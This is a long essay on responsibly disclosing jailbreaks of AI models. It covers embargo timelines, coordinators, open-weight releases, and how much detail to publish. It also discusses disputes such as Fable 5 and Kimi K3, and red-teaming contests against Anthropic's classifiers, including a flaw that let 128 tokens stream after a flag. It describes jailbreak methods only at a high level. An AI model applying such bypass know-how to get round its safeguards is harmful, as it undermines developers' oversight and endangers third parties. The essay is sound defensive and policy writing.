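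Fixes for jailbreaks are in one way easier to coordinate than fixes for software flaws. When a vendor ships a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack products from slower vendors. A change to a classifier on a developer's own servers reveals much less, so a fast developer can probably protect its users without exposing anyone else's if it doesn't describe the technique when it announces the fix. Developers can therefore act on different days, as long as the tester has told them all when she will publish.

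They are also harder because the tester has to try the technique on each model, under each company's usage policy, to learn which ones are affected. If she has no permission from some of the companies, she can send them a description and let them test it. These companies compete, so a developer that receives a report about its own model could try the technique on a rival's. The tester should say in her report who else has received it, or at least that others have.

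### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can't patch other people's copies of an open-weight model, so a long embargo protects less than it would for a hosted model. A warning is most valuable before the developer releases the weights.

Companies that host a model may be worth telling as well as its developer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the full weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so very few people could run it at home. Most users will get it from Moonshot or another host. These hosts can put classifiers around the model, even though they can't retrain everybody's copies. They are in much the same position as companies that build products on somebody else's software.

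CERT/CC recommends that the original vendor keep a channel open for warning those companies. If nobody knows who they all are, publication may be the only way to reach them, which favors publishing sooner. A tester could privately warn the largest hosts of an open model and then publish a general notice for the rest. But this only helps with hosts that want to prevent misuse. If an attacker runs the model on his own hardware, the tester can do little except decide how much to reveal.

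### The missing coordinator

A tester whose jailbreak works on six companies' models would want a coordinator who knows whom to contact at each. CERT/CC has coordinated jailbreak reports at least once, publishing a vulnerability note in April 2025 on two techniques that worked on services from several large AI developers. But it may decline a report, depending partly on how much it thinks it can help, and its procedures are based on the assumption that a vendor can usually produce a patch or a workaround.

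Other bodies do parts of the job. UK AISI and its American counterpart can reproduce a jailbreak and have contacts at the big developers. HackerOne passes reports to the companies that pay for its platform. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share vulnerability and threat information with one another, but independent testers aren't members. None of these bodies does for jailbreaks everything CERT/CC does for software, which includes accepting reports from strangers, finding the affected companies, setting a disclosure date and publishing a record.

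In March 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a way to fill this gap in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre's earlier paper was mainly about protecting testers, while this one was also about what happens to their reports. The proposal has three parts:

- Testers would file a standard AI flaw report. It would name the system and version, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and say which policy the behaviour violates and how often it occurs. Testers would also follow shared rules of conduct.
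- Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, including unsafe or biased answers, and would give good-faith testers a safe harbor.
- A shared coordination centre would send each report to every developer and other organisation that the flaw might affect.

The standard form would probably help most in the short term. Jailbreaks don't work every time, so if a report leaves out the model version and the success rate, the developer has an easy excuse to say it couldn't reproduce the problem. The form takes almost no effort, and a tester can use it without waiting for anyone else to agree.

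The coordination centre would hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place, making it a tempting target for thieves and spies. Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, as CERT/CC warns. The centre could reduce the risk by first telling each company only that its model seems to be affected, then sending the technique once a named person there agrees to handle it. It would still need money, staff who can judge a biology jailbreak, and the trust of companies that dislike one another.

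Developers and platforms have since built more of the second part than of the third. HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks and the two draft severity scales help a tester who has jailbroken one cooperative company's model. A tester whose technique works on several models, or whose report the developer ignores, is not much better off than she was in early 2025.

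### The developer who doesn't answer

On 27 July 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, first emailed Moonshot about its findings on Kimi K3. It sent a follow-up, then published the findings in September. Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it about the matter.

Mindgard waited long enough by the standards of software security. Its September publication came between five and nine weeks after the first email. The usual deadlines, CERT/CC's 45 days (which ended on 10 September) and Project Zero's 90 (25 October), are meant for vendors who may be working on a fix. When finders can't reach a vendor, CERT/CC says they may publish by themselves or ask a coordinator to keep trying. It adds that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after someone publishes a flaw or two without them. Moonshot fits that pattern, except that it took a journalist's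 question to get a response.

If a vendor replies at first and then goes quiet, CERT/CC considers it non-responsive after repeated attempts to reach it and at least two weeks of silence. Any agreed date must also have passed or, if there was none, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. Even then, the finder should send the vendor a copy of what she plans to publish a few days ahead, to give it a last chance to prepare.

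Still, an email and a follow-up are arguably a weak attempt to make contact. Messages from strangers get lost, and a firm that sells AI security testing benefits from publicity. A tester in Mindgard's position would have a stronger case if she had also tried a coordinator, a second address and a named employee, and had recorded the dates. But a company that offers a powerful model worldwide can reasonably be expected to read its mail, and Schneier was right that a finder's selfish motive doesn't make the information bad.

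The timing mattered more than the number of emails. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Mindgard sent its first email on the last day of that schedule. Even if Moonshot had replied immediately, it would have had almost no time to delay the release, and once the weights were out it could fix only its own service and future versions. A tester who finds a serious weakness in a model whose weights are about to be published should treat the release date as her deadline and write to the developer at once, even if her report is incomplete.

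A developer may also reply that the finding is out of scope, minor, or not a jailbreak. CERT/CC holds that a finder's obligation to the disclosure process ends once the vendor has reviewed her report and declined to act. A developer that calls a finding harmless has also given up its best argument for keeping it secret. But if the developer is wrong, the harm falls on third parties who never agreed to the risk. The tester should therefore decide what to publish based on her own assessment of the danger.

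### When to tell a government

Before publishing, CERT/CC generally shares information with people it trusts who can contribute to the solution, and sometimes with operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. It makes sense to apply the same test to governments and tell officials when they can do something useful that the developer can't.

Government officials can't help with most jailbreaks. The developer can change the model, and officials can read about the jailbreak later with everyone else. Telling officials early is useful if potential victims need a warning, for example if a jailbroken model is producing attacks on equipment that power companies use. Officials can also get an answer from a developer who ignores reports from strangers, and a technical institute can check whether the same technique works on other models.

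The tester should normally tell the developer first, because the developer can start work immediately and can correct mistakes in the report before anyone acts on them. It is still disputed whether Amazon did this before Andy Jassy spoke to officials about Fable 5. If attackers are already using the jailbreak to do serious harm, the tester should tell the developer and the government on the same day. In either case, both should receive the same written report. Anthropic complained in June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and a company can't easily fix or rebut a problem without a written description of it.

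Which officials she tells also matters. A safety institute can test the jailbreak, and a cyber defence agency can warn likely victims. An intelligence service may have reasons to keep a weakness secret for its own use, and the US government has a formal process for deciding when to do this with software flaws. A trade ministry may respond with the powers it has, as one did in June with export controls.

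An executive order of June 2026 created a federal clearinghouse in the United States to collect reports and pass them on to those who need them. CERT/CC had the same role in its early years, and reports piled up while vendors did nothing, until CERT/CC gave itself a deadline. The same could happen at the federal clearinghouse, so a tester considering it should ask beforehand whether it takes jailbreaks from independent researchers, who will see her report, and when the developer will receive it. If she doesn't get a clear answer about when the developer will receive the report, she should send it to the developer herself.

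Anthropic has promised to notify US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, so they are likely to learn of a serious one reported to Anthropic even if the tester doesn't tell them.

### A sequence with fallbacks

These steps assume the tester has already confirmed that her finding is real and roughly estimated how dangerous it is. If she has signed a confidentiality agreement, it may prohibit some of the later steps.

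1. Look for signs that attackers are already using the jailbreak. If they are, tell the developer and a cyber defence agency on the same day and forget about an embargo. If she can't tell, she should assume they aren't and ask the developer to check its logs.
2. Find the developer's address for jailbreak reports and read the terms before submitting anything. If there is no such address, use the one for security flaws. If the developer has a history of threatening researchers, ask a coordinator to pass the report on without her name.
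3. Send a written report with the model version, the success rate and a proposed publication date, 45 days away by default. For a model whose weights are about to come out, ask for a reply before the release. If nobody answers within two weeks, write again through a different channel and keep a record of both attempts.
4. Tell the other affected developers, and the main hosts of any open-weight model, and give them all the same date. If there are too many to handle, ask CERT/CC or a safety institute for help. If they decline, start with the companies whose models could do the most harm and shorten the embargo, since it will probably leak.
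5. Test the fix before the deadline, using variations as well as the original prompt. If it fails and the developer is making an honest effort, extend the embargo once, to a definite date. If the developer has stopped answering or declined to act, go to the next step.
6. If the jailbreak could cause serious harm and the developer won't deal with it, take the same report to a safety institute or cyber defence agency. If the first one doesn't respond within a couple of weeks, try one in another country, after checking whether export rules apply to any exploit in the report.
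7. Send the developer a copy of the planned publication a few days ahead, and publish on the date. If the technique is still dangerous and nobody can block it, publish only that it exists, which model it affects and when the developer learned of it.

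## Deciding how much to publish

Once the embargo ends, a tester still has to decide how much of her finding to publish. She could say only that she jailbroke a certain model, or post a prompt that anyone can copy and use. The right amount of detail depends on who would learn something new from it and whether the developer can still do anything about the jailbreak.

### Six levels of detail

| What the tester releases | What defenders get | What the public gets | What attackers get |
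|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim that a model has a jailbreak | A reason to look, but nothing to fix | Very little, since most models have jailbreaks | Almost nothing |
| A success rate, with the hours of work and number of tries | A sense of how urgent the problem is | A way to compare models | A hint about which model to attack |
| Redacted output | Some help in judging severity | Some evidence that the claim is true | Little, unless the redaction is careless |
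| The class of technique | An idea of what to test their own models for | A rough understanding of what went wrong | A shorter search, if they are skilled |
| The working prompt | The means to reproduce and block it | The means to check the claim | A jailbreak they can use until somebody blocks it |
| The harmful output | Little that the prompt didn't give them | Proof, for the few people who can judge it | Help they can use even after a fix |

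If the tester has already sent the developer a full private report, the developer learns nothing new when she publishes the prompt. Among defenders, only other developers, companies that build on the model, and researchers can still learn from it. Her case for publishing is therefore much weaker if she has also told everyone whose model the prompt affects.

A jailbreak prompt and the output it produces carry different risks. A good fix makes the prompt nearly useless, so the prompt may become safe to publish. But a developer can't recall working instructions for a chemical weapon once they are public, so the tester should never publish them, however old the jailbreak is.

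UK AISI's report on GPT-5.5 shows how broadly a jailbreak worked and how long it took to develop, without giving readers enough detail to copy it. *The Fix Was In* quotes the institute's finding that its universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks, and took experts six hours to develop.

People believe UK AISI because it is a government institute with a record of such tests. An anonymous tester who published the same two facts would probably be doubted more, which gives independent testers a reason to post their outputs. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Pliny announced a jailbreak on X and listed a nerve agent and malware among the subjects. OpenAI had opened a $500,000 challenge for finding new risks in the models, but Pliny posted the jailbreak publicly instead of reporting it privately, according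 to Dataconomy (2025). Even screenshots may not resolve doubts about a tester's claims, as Pliny's later dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5 showed.

An independent tester can ask a safety institute or a respected researcher to reproduce the jailbreak, then publish their confirmation instead of the evidence. She can also publish a hash of the prompt, a short code that a program computes from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt or prove that it works, but it lets her prove later that she had the prompt when she published the hash.

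The hardest choice is whether to name the class of technique, because a description that helps another developer may also help a skilled attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but would let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed period. They also say that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples, which makes knowing the class more useful to developers.

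Barton-Cooper has since published findings on a universal jailbreak roughly along these lines. He gave success rates for 23 models and named the general techniques, all already in the literature, but withheld the prompt and how it combined those techniques. A tester who isn't sure whether her description reveals too much could ask a colleague who knows jailbreaks to try to rebuild the prompt from it. If the colleague can do it in an afternoon, an attacker probably could too.

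### When publication helps defence more than offence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a general way to think about how much to publish. They were responding to a debate about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI declined to release in full in 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Both sides borrowed their reasoning from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure, while critics replied that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

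Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison with software was apt. They asked when publishing reduces misuse, starting with what attackers gain from it.

An attacker gains nothing from a publication if he would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it himself or hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. He also gains nothing if he can't understand or apply what he reads. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

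The level of detail published affects who it helps. A description of a jailbreak technique mainly helps people who already know how to prompt models but haven't found this one, while a working prompt helps anyone who can copy and paste, although they may still not know what to do with the model's answer.

Testers often say that attackers already know these techniques, and sometimes they are right. An attacker with a collection like 0DIN's, which already held the 11 working Fable 5 jailbreaks that Hall reported, would have gained little from one more of the same kind. But 0DIN is a security company, and criminals don't necessarily have access to its collection.

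Shevlane and Dafoe reject a related excuse, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasoned like that, nobody would hold anything back. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Jailbreak testers do find similar attacks independently, as Barton-Cooper and Pliny did when they built universal jailbreaks from similar ideas. On Shevlane and Dafoe's view, neither tester could justify publishing a working prompt by pointing out that the other might.

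Publication helps defenders if it tells them something they didn't know or gets more people working on a solution. How much it helps also depends on whether a good solution exists and whether it can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, since a vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically.

In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant the expensive work of changing locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the disclosure customs of computer security, where flaws are much cheaper to fix.

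A jailbreak of a hosted model falls between the two, because a fix reaches every user at once but may not remove the whole weakness. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is closer to the master key.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that some AI systems exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, fraudsters used software that imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising a colleague by voice. This reason doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks, because a developer can at least try to patch a model, so their questions are more useful to a tester than their conclusion.

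They also left out every benefit of publication other than security. A post that slightly increases misuse may still be worthwhile if it shows customers or legislators that a company's safety claims are false. But a success rate often shows this just as well as a working prompt does.

### What happened after software flaws became public

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured how attackers responded to disclosure. They used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic they receive is suspicious. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They classed each flaw in each period as secret, published without a patch, or patched.

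In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch increased attacks by 0.74 per computer per day, and patching a published flaw reduced them by 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals that it exists, increased them by 0.25, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

These averages are not very reliable. The first three of the eight comparisons between periods account for nearly all of the 0.74, and the other five average roughly zero. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and a patch was associated with 0.17 more attacks rather than fewer. In a further model that accounted for the time since publication and patching, patches again reduced attacks on known flaws, while attacks jumped after publication and then slowly declined. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few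 popular ones could easily change the results.

Patches seem to have helped attackers as well as users. When a flaw was published with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days without one. The team attributes this to attackers learning about the flaw from the patch while many users were slow to install it.

Some evidence also supports the old argument that publicity makes vendors work faster. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study, whose authors included Arora and Telang, which concluded that vendors released patches sooner after early disclosure, and faster when CERT/CC made the disclosure. They also cite earlier theoretical work in which neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy.

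*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed in full to the public with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. According to a course summary from Temple University, it didn't change the total volume of attacks, but they came earlier and over a shorter time. If that is right, full disclosure is worst for people who can't protect themselves quickly.

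Keeping a flaw secret can also do harm, because attackers may already be using it. Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, in what are known as zero-day attacks. Nobody had previously linked 11 of those flaws to zero-day attacks. The Register (2012) reports that these attacks lasted 312 days on average, and that the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure.

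Both numbers are easy to misuse. The 312-day figure covers only flaws that attackers had already found, so it doesn't show that attackers know about most secret flaws. The 100,000-fold increase is the maximum, not the average. The attacks also took place between 2008 and 2011, on computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the security company Symantec. Still, the study gives some support to both sides. A flaw can do damage for most of a year before the public knows about it, and far more attackers may use it once it becomes public.

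The figures on patches are the least relevant to jailbreaks of hosted models, because customers don't have to install the fix, so attackers can't target those who are slow to do it. Publication itself may be more dangerous than it was for software in 2003, because attackers can use a jailbreak prompt immediately, while a description of a software flaw often leaves them to write the exploit. But they have to send the prompt to the developer's servers, where the developer may spot it and ban them. The software studies are good evidence that publication can attract attackers and speed up fixes, but we can't infer from them how large either effect is for jailbreaks.

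### Evidence that criminals use published jailbreaks

Criminals and terrorists jailbreak models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Cambridge researchers found the terrorist group Boko Haram using language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and its cells training one another in jailbreaking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

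Neither account shows whether the attackers copied their techniques from X, bought them or worked them out by trial and error. The Cognitive Revolution also mentions that Google disrupted a group that had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, but doesn't say that the group needed a jailbreak.

There is better evidence that published techniques still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model also worked on its successor. So attackers could get useful material from public posts, and it would be surprising if none did. But there is little evidence that any particular published jailbreak led to a crime, and nobody seems to have measured how much publication increases misuse.

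Developers are best placed to measure how much publishing a jailbreak prompt adds to misuse. They could search their logs for the prompt and its close variants, then report how many accounts used it before and after publication. Many of those accounts would belong to curious people and other testers, so someone would also have to check what they asked for. Without that work, a developer who blames a tester for a wave of misuse has little evidence, and so does a tester who says attackers already had the prompt.

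### An example with invented numbers

Total misuse of a jailbreak is the number of uses per month multiplied by the months until the developer fixes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a few attackers have discovered a jailbreak by themselves and use it 20 times a month. If the tester publishes the prompt, that rises to 300.

| What happens | Uses per month | Months until the fix | Total uses |
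|---|---|---|---|
| Private report, slow fix | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Immediate publication | 300 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Immediate publication, faster fix | 300 | 0.25 | 75 |
| Private report, prompt fix | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Publication can therefore be better or worse than a private report, depending on how quickly the developer responds to each. Here publication multiplies monthly use of the jailbreak by 15, so it reduces misuse only if it cuts the time to a fix by a factor of more than 15. A developer that would have taken six months to fix the jailbreak after a private report would need to fix it within about 12 days of publication, and one that would have taken a month would have about two days.

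The tester usually doesn't know in advance whether the developer will act on a private report. Compared with publishing at once, reporting privately and waiting a month leads to 20 extra uses if the developer does nothing, but prevents 55 or 130 if the developer fixes the jailbreak in that month. This is a strong argument for reporting privately first, unless she already has good reason to think the developer will ignore the report.

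She may also be able to pressure the developer without publishing the prompt. Suppose she announces only the success rate and the date of her report. A few more attackers look for the prompt and monthly use rises to 25, but the embarrassed developer fixes the problem in two months. That makes 50 uses, fewer than in any row of the table except the last.

Something similar may happen with phones, where "jailbreak" means removing the maker's software restrictions. In October 2026, researchers from the security company Calif showed an audience in Paris that they could jailbreak a new iPhone, but didn't publish the technical details. Apple released an update on 26 October that fixed most of the flaws, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). The article doesn't give the date when Calif first told Apple, so Apple may have been working on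 the fix before the demonstration.

If no fix is possible, publishing a jailbreak can't shorten the time it keeps working. The private jailbreak, at 20 uses a month, is used 240 times in a year, and the published one is used 3,600 times. With different numbers, publishing would still add misuse whenever it added users. A fix is usually impossible for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

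Publishing a jailbreak prompt after a partial fix can still increase the number of successful attempts. Suppose 20 attempts a month succeed before the fix. The developer then blocks 90% of attempts, and the tester publishes her prompt. If there are 300 attempts a month after publication, 30 will succeed.

Security researchers sometimes publish working attacks on flaws that nobody can repair. In June 2026, the firm Paradigm Shift released code that exploits a flaw in the chips of iPhones from the XS to the 11 series, after reporting it to Apple. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) explains that no update can remove the vulnerable code because it is built into the chip. The attack sends data over USB while the phone is starting up, so an attacker normally needs physical access to the phone. That limits the harm, but the published code still helps anyone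 who steals an affected phone. Publishing a remote attack on every such phone would have been much harder to justify.

The example so far treats every use as equally harmful. To compare real cases, the tester would have to multiply the number of uses by the average harm per use. If freely available models give the same answers, the technique adds almost no capability, and the total harm is small whichever option she chooses. On the published evidence, Amazon's technique for Fable 5 was close to this case. Posting it would have added many users but given them little they couldn't get from a weaker model.

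Averages are a poor guide when one use could be catastrophic. If a jailbreak gave real help with a biological weapon, a single capable group among the 300 users could do more damage than all the others together. A tester who finds a jailbreak like that should take it to a government institute. She shouldn't publish the prompt to make a slow developer act faster, even if publishing seems better on average.

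### Pliny's decision in July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Pliny said publicly that a universal jailbreak technique existed and that Pliny was withholding it, partly for fear of more model bans. When gpt-oss was released a year earlier, by contrast, Pliny had announced a jailbreak almost immediately.

No developer or independent tester appears to have confirmed the technique, so the public has only the claim itself. The claim isn't absurd, because experts often find universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned one for GPT-5.6 Sol ten days later, though they didn't connect it with Pliny.

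If the technique works as Pliny described, withholding the prompt was probably right. A universal jailbreak is broad by definition and a working prompt takes little skill to use, so publishing one would add more misuse than publishing a narrower or more difficult technique. Publication is also less likely to lead to a quick fix, because a developer that blocks the posted version may miss variations of it.

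It is unclear whether Pliny also told the developers. If not, the decision not to publish the technique is much harder to defend, because withholding it does little to stop attackers who find it independently. In the invented example, a jailbreak that nobody reports is misused 20 times a month. After seven and a half months, that adds up to as much misuse as publishing it immediately and getting a fix in two weeks.

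The fear of bans was understandable less than four weeks after Fable 5's return. A tester can reasonably consider that causing a panic could leave ordinary users without the model. But the June order followed a private report by Amazon, so keeping a technique off social media doesn't guarantee that a ban will be avoided.

Pliny might not feel safe reporting privately either, because Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. A tester who thinks officials will overreact may therefore tell nobody. That would be bad for the government too, because the weakness would stay open and officials wouldn't know about it.

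Fear of a ban is also a weaker reason for secrecy than fear of misuse. If a jailbreak makes a model seriously dangerous, temporarily restricting the model may be the right response, and the people deciding whether to do so need the evidence. Pliny could have given the evidence to the affected developers and a safety institute, asked the institute to confirm it, and published only the confirmation and the date.

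Nothing published since July seems to show that Pliny released the technique or that a developer fixed it, and no later ban is known to be connected with it. That isn't evidence that withholding the technique prevented a ban, since Pliny may not have had a working technique, or officials might have ignored its release.

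## The argument that testers do what security practice expects

However much of her finding a tester publishes, she may have to defend looking for it in the first place. Defenders of public testing usually compare it to security research on ordinary software, where outsiders attack products so that makers and users learn what is wrong with them. Applied to AI models, the argument goes like this:

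1. The public relies on what developers claim about their guardrails.
2. Such a claim means little until determined people have tried to break the guardrail.
3. Developers have an interest in good results, so some of those people should be independent.
4. Hostile users will attack the guardrail whether or not anyone tests it openly.
5. Someone who attacks it openly and reports what she finds is therefore filling a role that security practice expects.
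6. She didn't create the capability she reveals, because the developer had already built it into the model.

If this argument is right, a tester deserves no blame merely for showing that a guardrail fails. She might still deserve blame for how she announced the failure, and several common objections to testers are really about the announcement.

### Who makes the argument

In *Why I attack* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, writes that "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken". He argues that no benchmark can show a defence is secure, because the attack that matters is the one somebody designs for that particular defence. He says he has broken more than 30 published defences against one type of attack on machine-learning models. Carlini now works at Anthropic, according to *Nicholas Carlini*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, but he wrote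 the essay two years before the Fable 5 dispute.

AI Village, which has run two public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, applies similar reasoning to policy. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) describes jailbreaks as "a fundamental limitation of LLMs", not a fault peculiar to Anthropic, and concludes that no government could consistently demand perfect resistance. The US Defense Department took part in one of the DEF CON events. This is some evidence for step 5, since the department is unlikely to join an activity it considers illegitimate.

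AI Village also helped draft the open letter that security experts addressed to Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross on 14 June 2026, two days after the Fable 5 shutdown. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. The letter had just over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 a few days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Fortune (2026) lists Bruce Schneier, Katie Moussouris and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency, among the signatories.

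The signatories asked the government to lift the controls. They wanted it to base AI rules on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to restrict models only as far as public safety requires. They argued that Amazon's technique had produced a code review, not an offensive capability, and agreed with Anthropic that other models could do the same.

The letter defends Fable 5 and the security work people do with it, so signing it does not necessarily mean supporting Pliny. The signatories also described the reported bypasses differently. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated Fable 5's restriction as broken, whereas Moussouris denied that Amazon's finding was a bypass.

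SC Media reported on two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the export controls, accused some signatories of playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after earlier describing them as a threat. Zack Korman, the co-founder of an AI security start-up, said that statements in the letter contradicted each other and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The letter does contain some tension, because the signatories complained that defenders had lost "the best models" but also wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Both statements could be true if Fable 5 was somewhat better at defensive work overall and the output that alarmed officials was available elsewhere.

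### What Anthropic learned by inviting attacks

Anthropic's own tests are good evidence for step 2. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

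Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 of those invited took part over two months and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

One reported jailbreak seemed at first to have succeeded. The team then discovered that the classifier had flagged the answer, but the system could go on sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the flag. The fault was in the software around the classifier, so testing the classifier alone would have missed it.

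In the contest that HackerOne described, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make an improved version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four teams did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. If the contest had ended after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody had passed every level.

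The result of the public contest shows how much a claim of robustness depends on who has attacked a system and for how long, but it doesn't prove that a crowd is better than invited testers. The invited testers faced a stricter prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In the public contest, an automated grader told participants how they were doing, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it says it would update them in real use.

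The testing also led to a better design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that red-teamers sent 695,000 queries to a classifier system of the 2025 type and found 13 serious weaknesses. Four were jailbreaks that drew answers to all the target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The attacks showed Anthropic what to change, and it replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with a classifier that reads them together. Red-teamers sent the new system 226,000 queries and found two serious weaknesses, one of them a universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find. With so few successes, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

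However, all these testers worked on Anthropic's terms. Their results are a good reason for developers to invite attacks, but they don't by themselves show that uninvited attacks are necessary.

### If nobody can patch it

Software researchers expect a report to lead to a patch, but a jailbreak may have no complete fix. Step 2 looks less attractive if the developer can't repair the weakness, because finding it may mostly help attackers.

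But even a partial repair can be worth having. The red-teamers' jailbreaks were useful to Anthropic even though the redesigned system wasn't perfect. A developer that can't fix a jailbreak can still delay a release or limit who uses the model, if it knows about the problem.

Carlini goes further and argues that researchers should publish sooner when a flaw is harder to patch. His main example is Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago that adds subtle noise to artists' pictures so that AI models can't learn from them properly. Artists can't upgrade the protection on a picture they have already posted, because someone may have saved a copy. Carlini helped write a paper showing how to defeat Glaze, and sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors. He saw no reason to wait for a patch, since every day's delay meant more artists might post work with a protection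 that had failed.

His reasoning fits Glaze because the artists at risk could learn of the attack and stop relying on the tool. Most potential victims of a jailbreak have no such choice. If a terrorist uses a jailbreak to make a weapon, the people he attacks may never have used the model, and reading about it wouldn't have protected them.

Another of Carlini's cases is closer to that of a jailbreak with no known fix. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw that would have let him change other students' enrolment, or withdraw them from the university, if they visited a web page he controlled. The people who had built the system were long gone, and students had to use it. He did not disclose the flaw publicly for four years, because attackers could have exploited it immediately and knowing about it would have made nobody safer. By the same reasoning, a tester can look for a jailbreak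 that may have no fix and tell the people who can limit the damage, but she should not make the method public.

### When the guardrail is nearly all there is

People depend more on a guardrail when the model behind it is more dangerous. This strengthens the case for testing in step 1, but it also means a successful attack could do more harm. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept for a flaw, but that only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that no one could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and ask for all its security bugs.

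Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the guardrails presumably account for much of the difference Stamos offered as reassurance. Somebody who got past all of them might have something close to Mythos 5.

The best reply is that leaving a guardrail untested does not protect the public from an attacker who can break it. If Fable 5's guardrails were weak, Anthropic and the government needed to know before an attacker did. But the danger still limits which tests are acceptable. Anthropic held its 2025 contest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it already offered without the new classifiers, so contestants gained little new power by winning. A similar contest with prizes on a public model as capable as Fable 5 could teach hundreds of strangers how to get at abilities the developer meant to withhold. Starting with a small, supervised group would be safer for such a model. An independent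 tester who has only the public version should stop once she has shown that the guardrail fails, and not go on to collect dangerous answers.

### Who chooses the target

Developers decide what counts as success in their own contests, which is one way their interest in good results (step 3) can affect what the public hears. In February 2025 Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. A headline that nobody found a universal jailbreak leaves out that participants in the prototype test did extract some harmful information, though none got more than six of the ten answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

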